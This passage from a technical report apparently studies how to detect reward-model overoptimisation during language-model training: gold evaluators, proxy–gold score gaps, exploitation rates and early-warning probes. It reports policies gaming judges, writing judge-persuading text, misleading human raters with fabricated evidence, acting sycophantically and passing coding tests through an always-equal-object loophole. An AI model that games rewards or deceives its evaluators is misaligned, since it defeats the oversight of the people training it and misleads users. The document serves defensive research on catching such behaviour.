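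These figures provide only limited reassurance about the panel. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of the study's two training judges, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so by this test the panel was no closer to the experts than one of the judges it had to check. The weaker training judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3 and 74.5, and the training reward it gave rose much further than the panel's. The experts also marked answers from older GPT-4 models, using different rubrics. The comparison therefore shows that the panel can apply a rubric competently, but it doesn't measure how well the panel judges a policy that has learned to exploit a training judge's weaknesses over hundreds of steps.

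Three judges are also worth less than three independent opinions. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of n judges, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Averaging the verdicts of n judges divides the variance of the error by n if their errors are independent. If the errors have correlation ρ, the shared part doesn't average out, and the effective number of independent judges, n_eff, can never exceed 1/ρ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three frontier judges from different companies on 400 pairs of answers. Each was 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent judges. In a set of six, judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company.

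*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar result: nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had each labelled. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, but independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The panel also did no better than its best member, apart from a difference of 0.2 points on one dataset. Classifying sentences is very different from judging essays, and people often disagree about these items, but Hossain and colleagues' results on whole answers support the same conclusion.

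Adding weaker models can make a panel more diverse. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier judges, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority verdicts were right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for those of the three frontier judges from different companies.

For a gold evaluator, the most important error correlation is with the proxy reward model. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find mistakes that judges share, and a developer can include the reward model in that comparison. The developer can then compare the gold evaluator's error rate on answers the reward model gets wrong with its overall error rate. If the first is far higher, the gold evaluator shares the reward model's blind spots.

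### When the gold judge has helped to train the proxy

A gold judge can lose its independence when developers use its scores to make the training judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the open model gpt-oss-120b as gold and trained smaller judges on its scores. Policies trained against judges that scored without reasoning overoptimised in the usual way, and larger judges of this kind only delayed the fall in gold reward.

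The researchers then trained other judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. Policies trained against these judges got very high scores from the gold judge on both training and test prompts. When the researchers read 100 answers from one of these policies, a small Llama model, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked and had learned to write text that persuaded judges to give it high scores. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target this trick, but the judge still gave the policy high scores. GPT-4.1, judging on a different benchmark, preferred the policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. Both judges are OpenAI models, so a judge from another company might have done better, but the researchers didn't test that.

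When the team trained reasoning judges without the gold judge's written reasoning, the exploitation showed up in the gold scores again. The judges trained on that reasoning had probably learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its judgement. Shared weaknesses are the worst case for someone watching the proxy–gold gap, because both scores rise together and no trigger based on them will go off. A judge whose reasoning helped to train the proxy should therefore not serve as gold. Having someone read a sample of high-scoring answers whenever gold scores come in would also help, since that was enough to expose this policy.

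### Gaps in the rubric

A gold judge can also miss a problem because it follows the same instructions as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by asking their panel to compare the original model with the trained one, with and without the rubric. They used a medical policy trained with the stronger judge, which had applied the rubric fairly accurately throughout. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but the same three judges preferred the original model on 78.4% without it.

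The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training had improved completeness and made everything else worse. The rubrics' weighting may be the reason. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of wording, and less than 9% went to being correct or leaving something out. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, which gave them more chances to meet a criterion but also to make a false claim. It is possible to list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every way the answer could be padded or wrong.

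The result held in all four main training runs. A more accurate training judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and reduced it further in science, but even in the best case the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the overall rating also fell, but only from 4.64 to 4.41.

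However, even the judges without a rubric had a prompt that defined the qualities in the table, with instructions to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. These instructions come close to describing how the trained model had gone wrong. No people compared the two models' answers, so we can be more confident that the panel's preference depended on its instructions than that the trained model was worse.

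Gold evaluators that use the training judge's rubric can catch cases where that judge misapplies it, but they can't reveal what the rubric leaves out, even if there are many of them from different companies. At least one gold evaluator should therefore be given only the question, the answer, and instructions written without reference to the rubric.

### People as fallible gold

Human raters may miss the same errors as a reward model, even though human judgement seems the obvious gold standard because the model is meant to imitate it. The model learns from its labellers' oversights, and similar raters may overlook the same things when they check the policy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers. Some raters had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage, and were shown the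 policy's argument for that answer. Others had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests.

After training, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, although correctness barely improved. In the reading task, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. In programming, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The policies had become better at inventing evidence and keeping a false argument consistent. The programming policy was rewarded for passing each problem's two simplest tests, which imitated the simple tests raters tended to write. After training, some of its wrong programs passed every test the raters tried.

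Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with this experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, and that the policy's copy was so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer correctly. The policy could therefore learn to sound convincing but could hardly learn to be correct. When they reran one of the two reading settings with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the proxy reward. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, although their paper doesn't mention it.

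Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human raters or rerun the programming task, where they found the setup had cut off about a third of the prompts. The raters in the original study did make these mistakes, so the study shows that people short of time can approve more wrong answers from a policy that has not improved. But it is poor evidence of how often this happens when the reward model and policy have the information they need.

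Models may become more persuasive when they are rewarded for persuasion itself. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models trained to argue about historical criminal trials, with a reward based almost entirely on how far they shifted a listener's belief. The models used misaligned strategies more often, including fabricated evidence, and the increase was largest when the listener was harder to persuade. Ordinary preference training rewards persuasion less directly, but this result suggests choosing sceptical raters is not enough protection.

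Gold raters need more time and better evidence than the people who labelled the training data. In the study by Wen and colleagues, three to five people with no time limit determined the correct answers for the reading task, and an average of 34 tests determined whether a program was correct. Experts with access to sources can check a small sample in a similar way. The choice of raters also affects the next reward model. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that when oversight weakens, careless approvals become training data and encourage confident, simplified output that is even harder to oversee. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but its argument applies directly to any reward model retrained on hurried labels.

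### When quality signals disagree

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the evaluation and user test results. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

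The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the user test relied partly on the same kind of rating. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. The user test was therefore a poor independent check for sycophancy, because its participants could reward the same agreeableness as the training signal. The testers' impressions, which were right, came from a different kind of evidence. When measures disagree like this, it is better for a developer to give more weight to those that don't share a source with the training reward than to count how many are on each side.

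### Rules for holding gold out

Even a well-chosen evaluator stops being independent if its results leak into training. The developer should set aside the gold prompts before the run starts and keep them and any close copies out of the data for the reward model and the policy. This prevents memorisation, but it would not have exposed the policy that fooled Liu's gold judge on new prompts.

An AI judge also needs instructions, which people tune against labelled examples. The judge's agreement with those examples then overstates how well it performs on others. Wahi tuned a judge of code quality on 15 software directories until its scores exactly matched 80% of the human scores. With the same instructions, the judge matched only 51.9% on the full set of 54 directories. If the full set included the 15 and the judge did equally well on them again, it matched about 41% of the rest.

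Some of that drop may have occurred because engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to imitate them had scored the other 39. The 80% was still a bad forecast of the judge's performance on the set Wahi wanted to use it for. It is safer to tune the instructions on one set of human labels, measure agreement on another, and then freeze the judge's version, instructions and scale for the whole run.

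The people or programs adjusting the training should also get as little information as possible from the gold set. In Wahi's system, the component that rewrites prompts never receives the held-out cases, and the coordinating agent receives only their overall pass rate. A team training a language model can do the same by sharing the average gold score but not the individual verdicts. Anyone who reads answers to look for exploits should use a separate batch.

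### How repeated selection wears gold out

Measuring a policy with gold does no harm, but choosing between policies on the basis of the scores does. Suppose a developer has several saved copies of a policy that are all equally good, and each average gold score has a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations. The copy with the highest score will usually be one that was lucky. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, its score will be too high by the following amount on average:

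| Copies compared | Expected overestimate (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.11 |

In the illustrative run used earlier to estimate the gold peak, gold reward fell by only 0.03 standard deviations when training went 20% too far. Choosing the highest-scoring of 20 copies could overestimate its gold reward by enough to hide a fall three times as large. The overestimate will often be smaller, because neighbouring copies give similar answers and are scored on the same prompts. Scoring the chosen copy again on unused prompts removes this bias.

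However, new prompts don't correct the evaluator's own errors. If a gold judge overrates confident answers, choosing the copy with the highest gold score favours confidence. Using the same judge to choose the learning rate, the KL penalty and the next reward model favours it further. Each choice is a small round of best-of-n with the gold judge in place of the reward model. After enough rounds, the developer has optimised against the gold judge, even though the training algorithm never used its scores.

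A practical arrangement is to use one gold set to monitor the run and choose which checkpoint to keep, and another to score the chosen checkpoint once. Deciding when to stop also selects on the first set's scores, so the highest monitoring score shouldn't be used as the final estimate of quality. A small batch of expert labels, not used for any of these choices, can show whether the gold judge has become unreliable.

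Retraining uses up gold labels more directly. A reward model trained on them will tend to agree with them, so they can no longer test it. The developer then needs a new held-out set, with new prompts and answers from the current policy. It is best to divide the prompts into training and held-out sets at random before anyone labels them, so that nobody can choose which results to hold back after seeing them. If an AI judge supplied the labels for retraining, the new reward model may also have learned the judge's errors, so the next round needs a different judge as gold.

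## Tracking proxy and gold scores during a run

Once a developer has chosen a gold evaluator and frozen its settings, they can use it to score the policy at regular intervals and plot the results beside the proxy scores. The plot is useful only if nothing but the policy changes between points, and most of the procedure below is meant to ensure that.

### The measuring procedure

1. Before the run, set aside a fixed set of prompts that training never uses.
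2. At each scheduled checkpoint, generate answers to all of them with the same temperature, length limit and other sampling settings, and save the answers.
3. Score the saved answers with both the proxy and the gold evaluator.
4. Subtract the starting policy's average from each score, and put both on one scale.
5. Record the KL distance from the starting policy, the number of training steps, the average length of the answers and the share that hit the length limit.

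Published scoring schedules vary. *Rubric Dropout* scored its policies every 20 steps on 1,000 medical prompts or 368 science prompts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud et al.) used 300 prompts in each field every 25 steps. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) trained small policies for 6,000 steps at a time and scored them every 300 steps on 2,000 unseen instructions.

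The prompts have to stay the same at every checkpoint because scores depend heavily on them. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes how a team at Amazon trained an open model, reports the scores that one reward model gave to answers in several public preference datasets. Rejected answers in one dataset averaged 12.08, while preferred answers in another averaged −4.23. If a developer drew new prompts at each checkpoint, a change in the mix of prompts could look like progress or decline.

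Teams should also check that the evaluation prompts don't appear in the training data. In *Rubric Dropout*, the science training data came from the same benchmark as the evaluation prompts, and 335 of the 703 evaluation prompts also appeared in training. Because the team had saved the answers, it could report scores for the other 368 alone. The full set showed the same trends as those 368, but slightly weaker.

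Both evaluators need to score the same answers. Late in the main medical run of that study, the training judge's average score was 98.0% on the training prompts and the gold judge's was 28.2% on the evaluation prompts, a gap of 69.8 points. But the two judges were only 40.3 points apart on the evaluation prompts, so the other 29.5 points came from the change of prompts and rubrics.

Keeping the settings constant doesn't remove all the noise from the scores. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, evaluated one saved policy twice on the same 500 mathematics problems and got 74.85% and 73.90%. They attribute the difference to the software that generates answers in batches, which doesn't always give identical results.

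The developer can estimate KL distance by averaging the log-ratios of the sampled answers. This estimate is unbiased only if the answers come from the policy's full distribution, without a lowered temperature or a cut-off on unlikely words. The reference should be the original starting policy throughout, even if training restarts from a later copy. The developer can then compare two runs that moved at different speeds by matching them on KL distance, if both used the same training method.

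### Putting both scores on one scale

Two judges that apply the same rubric already give the same kind of percentage, so their scores only need centring. Reward model scores also need rescaling because their units differ. Gao and colleagues centred the scores, scaled the gold ones, and then multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant chosen so that the proxy's predicted preferences matched the gold model's as closely as possible.

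A simpler method is to standardise each evaluator's scores using the average and standard deviation of its scores on the starting policy's answers. The developer should calculate these once, at the start, and use them for the whole run. Recalculating them at every checkpoint would set both evaluators' average scores to zero each time and erase the trend.

### Why a widening gap is not yet harm

Suppose that each answer's proxy score is its gold score plus a random error unrelated to its quality. Training towards high proxy scores will favour good answers, but also answers with lucky errors. Gao and colleagues call this regressional error, a term from a classification of Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. If gold scores and errors are both normally distributed with an average of zero, then among answers with a given proxy score

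expected gold = proxy × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

With a gold variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.5, the multiplier is 1/1.5, or 0.67. Answers with a proxy score of 3 have an average gold score of 2, and those with a proxy score of 6 have an average of 4. The gap doubles from 1 to 2 and keeps growing as the proxy score rises, but the average gold score never falls. A developer who stopped this run because the gap had passed some limit would miss further gains in gold score.

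The size of the gap also depends on the scale. The table shows the same answers, with a raw proxy score of 3, on three scales.

| Treatment of the proxy score | Proxy | Gold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in its original units | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Divided by its standard deviation (1.22) | 2.45 | 2.00 | 0.45 |
| Multiplied by 0.67, to predict gold | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

The last scale has an advantage for monitoring because regressional error produces no gap on average, so a gap that opens later in the run suggests that the relationship between the two scores has changed. This requires the developer to estimate the multiplier from the starting policy's answers, preferably by comparing several answers to the same prompt, and keep it for the whole run.

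Gao and colleagues call such a change extremal error. In the wine-stain table, the reward model's preference for longer answers suited most of its training data but not the full-page answers that became common during the run, so gold reward fell while proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues expect that extremal error caused most of the falls in their gold curves, because regressional error alone would have kept gold reward rising. That inference depends on the formula's assumptions, and they acknowledge that errors with a different distribution could also make gold reward fall.

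A developer needs both the proxy and gold score curves. The gap between them is an estimate of how much the proxy overstates the policy's improvement. The slope of the gold curve shows whether more training is still making the policy better.

### Gold scores that fall while proxy scores rise

The experiments in *Rubric Dropout* show how little the size of the gap reveals about harm. The team trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as gold. (The study also tests a remedy, which hides some rubric criteria at each step. The results here are from the ordinary runs without it.)

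In the medical run with the largest policy, the proxy and gold scores both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200, then fell 21.5 points to about 46% by step 600.

| Average over steps 400–600, largest policy | Medicine | Science |
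|---|---|---|
| Gold peak earlier in the run | 31.2% | 67.5% |
| Gold score | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| Fall from peak, in points | 3.0 | 17.1 |
| Proxy–gold gap, in points | 40.3 | 37.2 |

The science policy lost nearly six times as much gold score as the medical policy, although its gap was slightly smaller. The smaller policies also ended below their peaks, by 3 to 5 points in medicine and 16 to 22 in science. The drops in medicine are less certain, because the highest of about 30 noisy scores is usually a little too high, and the team ran most settings only once.

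The team relies on the direction of the proxy and gold curves and ignores the size of the gap between them, since one judge may be more lenient than the other. A fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve up or down by the same amount, so it can't make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises.

The same argument applies when the judge's bias isn't a constant number of points. Suppose the training judge passes every criterion an answer meets, but also wrongly passes 40% of those it doesn't. If the policy improves from meeting 20% of criteria to meeting 30%, the judge's score rises from 52% to 58%. The gap between the judge's score and the true score narrows from 32 to 28 points, but both scores rise. As long as a judge's error rates stay constant and it passes met criteria more often than unmet ones, its score will move in the same direction as the true score.

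The exception, which the team admits, is a gold judge whose errors change along with the policy. If the judge scored long, templated answers too low, gold scores could fall as the policy adopted that style, even if quality stayed the same. As evidence that quality did decline, the team notes that late answers from the ordinary runs consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. However, every late science answer also hit the length limit, so part of the steep fall in science scores may have occurred because answers were cut off before making points the judge would have credited.

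### Counting overclaimed criteria

When both judges mark the same criteria, a developer can look behind the averages. *Rubric Dropout* defines the overclaim fraction as the share of criteria that the proxy judge accepts and the gold judge rejects. At step 600 of the medical run, the two judges' marks on 7,608 criteria divided as follows:

| | Gold accepts | Gold rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy accepts | 46.2% | 41.5% |
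| Proxy rejects | 2.5% | 9.8% |

The overclaim fraction is 41.5%. Subtracting the 2.5% of criteria where the proxy was too strict gives 39.0 points, the difference between the judges' pass rates. If the proxy had been too strict on another 20% of criteria, the difference would have been only 19 points with just as much overclaiming. The overclaim fraction therefore measures false credit better than the difference in pass rates does, though the two were almost equal in these runs because the proxy was rarely too strict.

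Tracking both scores also identifies criteria for someone to read. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and all three members of the gold panel refused it. In about a third, the criterion had two requirements and the answer met only one. The mix of mistakes barely changed during training or between judges, so examples collected early in a run should still be useful later.

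### How much of the new credit is wrong

The overclaim fraction includes mistakes the training judge would have made about the untrained policy. To isolate what training has just added, Mahmoud and colleagues devised the exploitation rate. They call a criterion newly credited if the training judge passes it at the current checkpoint but failed it at the previous one. The rate is then

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

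If the training judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies showed almost the same rise in medicine as the main 7-billion-parameter policy. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

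The rate measures how much of the latest apparent progress is false, but a high rate doesn't mean the policy is getting worse. In the science run with the weaker judge, the rate started at 63%, yet the panel's reward rose from 0.302 to 0.357 over the first 250 steps.

A rising exploitation rate doesn't necessarily mean that exploitation is increasing. The policy writes new answers at each checkpoint, so some criteria gain credit by chance. Suppose that 300 criteria are newly credited early in a run, 200 from real learning, with 20% wrong, and 100 from chance, with 70% wrong. The exploitation rate is 110/300, or 37%. If learning later stops and only the chance credits remain, the rate rises to 70%, even though the number of wrong credits falls from 110 to 70. Mahmoud and colleagues say that training produced more of the same kinds of error, which suggests that exploitation did grow in their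 runs. Anyone else using the measure should plot the number of wrong credits alongside the rate.

They also evaluated the medical policies on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, the benchmark with physician-written criteria. GPT-4.1 graded the responses, so neither the training judge nor the panel was involved.

| Step | Panel reward, weaker judge | HealthBench, weaker judge | HealthBench, stronger judge |
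|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 300 | 0.369 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 400 | 0.365 | 0.280 | 0.313 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weaker judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450. (The paper says a quarter, but its scores give 19%.) The policy trained with the stronger judge kept most of its improvement. The panel's reward for the weaker-judge policy was almost identical at steps 250 and 350, with a dip between them, so these measurements can only place the gold peak between steps 200 and 350. The weaker judge's reward was highest at or near the end of the run, so it gave no reason to stop training.

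### What averages hide

The average gap between proxy and gold scores can be zero even when the reward model badly mis-scores the answers that most affect training. For example, the errors cancel if it underrates 90 answers by 0.1 and overrates 10 others by 0.9. But if those 10 have the highest proxy scores, training will make answers like them more common.

Wolf and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of proxy scores with the whole distribution of gold scores, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They scale both sets of scores to have an average of zero and a variance of one. They then use a similarity function k, which equals 1 for two identical scores and shrinks towards 0 as the scores move apart, and calculate

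MMD² = average k(proxy, proxy) + average k(gold, gold) − 2 × average k(proxy, gold)

Each average covers many pairs of scores. If the two distributions are the same, a proxy score is on average as similar to a gold score as to another proxy score, and the terms cancel. The result is larger if the proxy scores include a cluster of high values that the gold scores lack.

Wolf and colleagues trained policies in four rounds, with a new reward model each time. In every round, the discrepancy fell at first, then rose as the policy moved far from its starting point. The rise was fastest in the first round. In later rounds, the average proxy and gold scores were closer, but the discrepancy still increased at large KL distances. The averages alone would therefore have made the reward model look more reliable than it was.

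MMD compares two collections of scores without matching them by answer. If the proxy gives three answers 1, 2 and 3 and the gold evaluator gives the same answers 3, 2 and 1, the distributions are identical even though the rankings are opposite. Restandardising the scores at each checkpoint would also hide a rising proxy average and a falling gold average if the distributions kept the same shape. MMD can't show whether the gold score is rising or falling, so it is best used as a supplement to the gold curve.

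Comparing scores answer by answer is often more informative. Agnihotri and Kapoor studied groups of eight answers to the same mathematics problem, with only one correct answer in each group. Their reward model ranked the correct answer highest in 59.3% of these groups, compared with 12.5% by chance. This matters for training because their algorithm makes an answer more probable when it scores above its group's average. For open-ended tasks, a developer can generate several answers to each prompt and compare the gold score of the answer the proxy scores highest with the group's average gold score. If that answer is usually below average, the proxy is now selecting for worse answers.

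### Runs in which no gap opens

The proxy and gold scores don't always diverge. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using a much larger judge model that estimated the probability that each final answer was correct. They had calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, so that answers it rated at 0.8 should be correct about 80% of the time. An answer key, which had no influence on training, provided the gold scores for all 25,600 answers the policy wrote.

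Over 100 steps, the judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the share of answers that were correct. The policy's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as when the researchers trained it on the answer key. A second judge, built on the same underlying model but less well calibrated, undervalued the answers by 0.09 to 0.13, but the policy trained with it also improved, to 75.5%.

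When the researchers trained only on problems that the original policy usually failed, the gap changed sign. The judge gave an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The researchers attribute this to the judge's calibration, which they had fitted on problems of mixed difficulty. The judge accepted 9–10% of wrong answers throughout training, so the gap came from the harder problems and not from the policy learning to exploit the judge.

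These results are encouraging, but they come from short runs on one subject, with one random seed for each reward. The longer run with the calibrated judge lasted only 100 steps, and a gap might have opened later.

A steady gap between proxy and gold scores is also reassuring only to the extent that the gold evaluator is reliable. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the stronger judge, the proxy and panel rewards stayed close throughout, but when the same panel judged without the rubric, it mostly preferred the original medical model.

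In the last stage of training, the Amazon team used an even less informative monitoring score. Chang and colleagues trained their model on scores from an open reward model and checked its progress every five steps on prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests. The same reward model scored the answers to these new prompts, so the check, which they call an external diagnostic, could detect overfitting but not overoptimisation.

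The team did use a different measure, win rate on Arena-Hard, both before and after this stage. It rose from 83.1% to 89.1% for difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% for creative writing. This is good evidence that the stage helped overall, but with only two measurements, we can't tell whether the win rate was still rising or already falling when training stopped.

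## Judging how early the divergence can be seen

Lead time is the amount of training between a reliable warning and a later peak in the gold score, and detection delay is the amount of training between the peak and a later alarm. Gold averages alone nearly always give a delay, because a developer cannot recognise a peak until the score has fallen below it by more than the noise. To get any lead time, the developer needs another measurement that changes sooner.

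### How far past the peak a fall becomes visible

The normalised reinforcement learning curve gives the distance at which the policy has lost a given share of its peak gain. The last two columns below apply this curve to the earlier illustrative run and to a run without a KL penalty whose gold reward peaks at step 300.

| Loss of peak gain | d relative to peak | KL relative to peak | Fall in the example (standard deviations) | Step, if the peak was at 300 |
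|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.33 | 1.8 | 0.09 | 400 |
| 10% | 1.48 | 2.2 | 0.18 | 444 |
| 20% | 1.70 | 2.9 | 0.36 | 509 |

If each gold average has a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations, the difference between two of them has a standard error of 0.07. The 5% loss is 1.3 times that standard error, so a developer could easily dismiss it as noise. The 10% loss is 2.5 times the standard error and much harder to dismiss, but by then the policy's KL distance is more than twice what it was at the peak.

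One published run allows a rough comparison with the formula. The medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with their weaker judge scored highest on HealthBench at step 200. It had lost 2–3% of its gain by step 250 and about 14% by step 300, so it passed the 5% mark somewhere between 1.25 and 1.5 times the peak step. By step 450 it still had at least three-quarters of its gain, whereas the formula predicts less than half. The run had a small KL penalty, which probably slowed the drift.

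A delay of this size is tolerable when the gold score follows a smooth curve. A developer who has kept earlier copies of the policy can go back to one near the peak, losing mainly the computing time spent since then. Earlier signals would save some of that time, but they matter most when quality falls too fast for scheduled gold checks to catch it in time.

### An early warning of hacking can be late for the gold peak

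Published lead times depend heavily on which later event they are measured to. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. The complete tests were the gold evaluator. The gold pass rate peaked at 49% near step 100 and fell to 12%, while the pass rate on the training tests rose to 86%.

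To get an early warning, the researchers kept a fixed set of cheating programs and questioned the model about them at each checkpoint. They asked whether the program solved the task, whether the training tests would accept it, and how it got past them. Two AI judges scored the replies from 0 to 5, and the researchers tracked the share of programs for which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions.

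This share passed 35% near step 124. Sustained hacking, which the researchers define as at least 25% of new answers cheating in two consecutive evaluations, began near step 164. The probe therefore gave about 40 steps' warning of sustained hacking, but the warning came about 24 steps after the gold peak. The researchers call the 35% threshold descriptive, so nobody has shown that a threshold fixed in advance would work as well.

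Gold reward fell well before hacking became common because the policy first drifted towards programs that passed the training tests but only some of the gold tests. A detector that counts only outright cheating would miss this stage.

Scores on two parts of the probe rose sooner. The model's scores for judging correctness passed the researchers' threshold at step 27 (73 steps before the gold peak), and its scores for predicting the training tests' results passed at step 47 (53 steps before). But a model can also use both abilities to write honest programs, so their appearance is a weak reason to stop a run.

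The full probe was better at forecasting later cheating. Checkpoints that had a high probe score but cheated in fewer than 5% of answers went on to average a 37% cheating rate 20 steps later. Checkpoints that had a low probe score but already cheated in 15–30% of answers averaged only 25% after the same interval.

The lead can also shrink after the first round of training. The researchers took a checkpoint that was already hacking and trained it on the gold tests for 80 steps. Hacking fell to 3%, but the probe score barely changed. When they restored the faulty tests, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A lead time measured early in a project may therefore be far too long for a policy that has already learned an exploit.

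### A cheap substitute for the gold panel

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a measurement that needs no judge, called the self-internalization gap. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in its instructions. The developer then calculates how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric and without it:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

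If the averages are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric, the gap rises towards zero. If the policy instead learns to satisfy the training judge in some other way, the gap stops rising or falls.

This works only if the answers written with the rubric stay good throughout training. They did in the two runs with the weaker judge, where the gold panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, far higher than the policy's ordinary answers at any checkpoint.

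Across the four main runs, the gap's correlation with panel reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise for the first half of a run will correlate strongly even if they peak at different times, so the positions of the peaks are a better test. The gap's peak was within 100 steps of the panel's in every run. With the weaker judge, the gap and the panel reward both peaked around the middle of training, while the training reward was highest at or near the end.

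The researchers repeated the medical run with larger policies. The gap and panel reward peaked together at step 250 for the policy with 7 billion parameters and at step 200 for the one with 14 billion. With 32 billion, the gap peaked at step 325 and panel reward was highest at step 400. The 75-step lead is uncertain because step 400 was the last checkpoint, so panel reward may not have peaked at all. Keeping the checkpoint with the highest gap would have lost at most 0.13 percentage points of panel reward in these three runs, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when choosing by training reward.

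The gap is therefore a good way to reduce the number of gold scores needed, but there is little evidence that it gives advance warning. A developer can tell that it has peaked only after it starts to fall. It also misses whatever the rubric misses. With the stronger judge, the gap kept closing until the end of the medical run, although the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric. Each setting had only one training run, so the 100-step figure could be larger in other runs.

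### Stress tests and outliers

An answer that deserves its score should keep most of it when someone changes the layout but not the content. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, built a detector on this idea. It rewrites each answer five times in a different format and five times with paraphrased or condensed content, then measures how far the training judge's score drops:

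G = format drop / (format drop + content drop)

If reformatting an answer lowers its score by 0.3 points and rewriting its content lowers it by 0.1, G is 0.75. The researchers flag answers with a G above 0.6, because their scores depend more on layout than on substance. Alongside this test, they check reasoning and track the correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores.

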